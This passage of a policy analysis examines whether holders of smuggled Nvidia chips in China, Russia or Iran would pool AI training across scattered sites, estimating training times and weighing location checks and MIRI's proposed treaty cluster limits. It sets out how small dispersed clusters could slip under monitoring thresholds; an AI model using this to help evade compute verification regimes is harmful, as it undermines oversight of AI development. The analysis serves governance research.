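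The Shanghai loan filings show that lenders have accepted restricted hardware as collateral. Nvidia describes its servers as "financeable assets", although it was defending sales to a start-up in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Collateral is useful only if a lender can resell it, and even old servers with A100s have tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The Shanghai loans are imperfect evidence, since a local government agency owns one of the lenders and may have had other reasons to support the project.

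Nvidia also argues that smuggling is too small to matter. It told Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one per cent, "a drop in the bucket", and that tens of millions of its chips were in service in approved countries. If the percentage refers to those chips, half of one per cent of 20 million is 100,000. US officials believe China has smuggled more than 115,000 restricted chips, according to Engadget's account of a Bloomberg report.

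Most of these difficulties also affect a buyer who pools. Eight small sites have as many broken chips as one large site, and technicians have to travel between the sites. Only networking and power supply are much easier at smaller sites.

### Four holders

The gain from pooling depends on what one site can do alone and who owns the others. Each holder in the table attempts a training run that would be slow at just one of its sites. Times are in days.

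| Holder | Training run | One site alone | Pooled | One building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with 256 chips, joined by seven others like it | DeepSeek-V3 | 430 | 72 to 85 | 54 |
| Company with 2,400 chips, joined by another like it | DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 118 | 62 to 71 | 59 |
| Company with 30,000 chips at three sites | 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4 | 290 | 109 to 127 | 98 |
| State with 100,000 chips at twenty sites | Grok 4 | 2,900 | About 280 | 146 |

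The first row uses DeepSeek's pace on H800s, and the others assume H100s at 40% utilisation. The pooled times include 5% for waiting. The lower pooled times use Google's measurements of the penalty, and the higher ones use Epoch AI's curve. The twenty-site figure is based only on Epoch AI's curve. All the pooled times are extrapolated from much smaller models.

**A laboratory with fewer than 300 chips** can fine-tune large open models and train small ones from scratch. With 256 H100s, it could do as much computation in less than two months as it took to train Covenant-72B, the largest training run completed over the internet. Pooling would let it help train a much stronger model, but only if it found partners of similar size. Most of the universities in Chinese procurement records have ten chips or fewer, far too few to hold a copy of DeepSeek-V3.

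The partners would also have to agree on what to train, when to train it and who may use the result. In the usual method every site holds the full model, so each partner could keep a copy and use it freely. One careless partner could spoil the run for everyone. Most laboratories bought their chips for particular projects and would have to pause those projects for almost three months.

Renting chips abroad is simpler. Under the November 2026 rules, a Chinese laboratory can still rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s abroad without a licence, three times what it has. The whole run would cost $17 million even at three times the rent that DeepSeek assumed for V3. If the laboratory had 32 servers with H200s, it could cover that by selling them for about $29 million at the mainland prices CNA reported in October.

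**A company with 2,000 to 5,000 chips** can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a few weeks if the chips are all in one place. If they are spread across several sites, the company can move them to one, because even 5,000 H100s need only about 7 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. DeepSeek would be in this position if it has the "several thousand" smuggled Blackwells described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

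Pooling with a second company would cut V4-Pro's training time from about four months to just over two. The penalty for training across two sites is small, but the obvious partner is a competitor that would end up with the same model. Many companies could accept the longer run instead.

For a company that rents out chips, lost income may matter more than the cost of pooling sites or moving chips. Sharetronic's 2,464 chips would earn about $10.6 million in 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. If the company used them for its own training run, it would lose that income whether or not the chips were together, so it would probably let a customer pay for the run.

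**A company with tens of thousands of chips** has the best reason to pool. It already owns every site, so it doesn't have to share a model with a rival, and splitting training across three large sites loses little efficiency. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google did something similar when they trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, although the distances between the centres are not public.

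Power also becomes a serious constraint at this size. A site for 30,000 H100s would need about 42 megawatts. Engadget reports that the Thai company in the Super Micro case would have needed 100 megawatts of data-centre space for all the servers it bought. Few existing buildings have that much spare power, even in a country with plenty of electricity.

Such a company may still decide not to pool. It probably uses many of its chips to answer customers' queries, and trial runs can take up most of the rest. It could reserve one site of 10,000 chips for training and keep using the other two for queries and trial runs. A GPT-4-sized run would then take about two months. Pooling becomes worthwhile when the company wants a model much larger than GPT-4 and can't wait most of a year for it.

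**A state that can direct many owners** can pool their sites without first bringing the chips under one owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s in twenty data centres of 5,000 each. Together they could match Grok 4's training computation in about nine months, while a single site would need eight years.

But a government that can order twenty companies to pool their chips can also order them to send the chips to one place. It could take four months to move them and still finish sooner than by pooling. China also has very large sites that run on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. Pooling would suit a government that wanted to start at once or return the chips to their owners afterwards. The owners would lose the chips for nine months either way, or longer if they had to wait for the servers to come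 back.

### Russia and Iran

Smaller states may lack a large stock of legal chips like China's, so smuggled chips could matter more to them. The Chinese reseller Runli Tech advertised 80 B300 servers to Russian buyers and listed two H200 servers on the same day. TechRadar values the 80 servers at roughly $80 million, based on April's grey-market price.

Trade records show that Runli shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years. One customer was PSK Patriot, an electronics firm in St. Petersburg that says it supplies equipment for state defence orders. The records don't identify the maker of the processors, so they don't confirm that the 80 servers on offer were delivered.

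If the servers did arrive, they could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in ten weeks. They would need only a few megawatts, so a Russian buyer could put them in one building. WireScreen notes that Russia is not developing leading AI models and that advanced chips there mainly serve the defence industry. If that is right, the servers would more likely go to several firms for design and simulation work, which wouldn't require pooling sites.

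There is even less evidence about Iran. Gerut names it as a target of US export controls but describes no shipments of AI servers there. In general, the fewer chips a state has, the less technical need it has to pool sites, because one data hall can hold them all. It would still need to pool sites if it could not safely keep all its chips in one hall.

### If location checks become common

A Chinese owner has little reason to scatter chips today, because keeping them is apparently legal. Location checks would affect the supply of smuggled chips more than whether owners scatter them. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The Commerce Department could then require regular proof as a condition of export.

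At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Gerut reports that Congress was considering several export-control bills in May, including the Chip Security Act.

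A location check shows where a chip is, but not how many others are at the same site. A missing server would raise the same alarm whether it had gone to a site with eight chips or 8,000, so the checks don't give buyers a reason to prefer small sites. They would make new chips harder to get, which would raise the value of those already in China, including the ones at scattered sites.

Investigators can identify a chip without locating it. Tom's Hardware reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom but couldn't tell where they were. The chips would fill four servers.

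### If a treaty limits the size of clusters

An agreement that China joined and enforced would matter much more, because owners of unregistered clusters would then have something to fear from their own government. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to locate and monitor AI chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

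Under the draft, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, would have to be in a declared facility. One server with eight B200s would exceed the limit, and a laboratory with 256 H100s would have 16 times the limit. Chips at different sites would count as one cluster if they worked together, or if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits per second.

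The draft would also require developers to get approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit these thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower one and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily complete an illegal run.

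Several provisions address scattered chips. Governments would have 120 days to bring all clusters above the limit into declared facilities. They could not break up clusters to avoid this requirement, or spread chips over so many places that monitoring became infeasible. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also mention a gradual version, in which countries would first declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and then those above 10,000 a month later.

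Pooling weakens any rule based on cluster size, because many small clusters can do the work of one large one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspectors might have to monitor much smaller data centres, and that even small advances in pooling could cause serious problems. Much of AI governance relies on large training runs being physically visible, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a possible future in which that visibility erodes within a decade. It also cites research that calls limits on chip networking "increasingly questionable", because training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. Some developers of pooling methods welcome this change, and *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that such methods could let networks of smaller actors train capable models without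 centralised infrastructure.

MIRI found that the first version of its proposed cluster limit made illegal pooled training more feasible than intended, because it counted computing speed but not memory. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI added a memory limit for this reason. The paper estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites, for a total in the tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any of them might report it. MIRI therefore thinks such a project would almost certainly be discovered. The cost and site estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

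At today's scale, pooling is a much bigger problem for a limit of 10,000 chips than for one of 16. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each would all fall below the higher limit, and each is a practical size for one operator to run. Under the lower limit, even 2,048 H100s would have to be split across 128 sites.

Better training methods would weaken the limits even if nobody pooled sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year to provide the same protection. This is one reason their draft also restricts research.

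A government could instead limit the total computation available to each developer. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number needed. They are more worried about developers who split one run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold, and want providers to check their customers and share information. The US rental rule already addresses part of this problem by adding up the capacity of linked data centres.

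*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would limit computation, using hardware that reports its use directly to the agency. The limits would apply whether the chips were in one building or a hundred, as long as all of them reported. Smuggled H100s don't have this reporting hardware, and Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.
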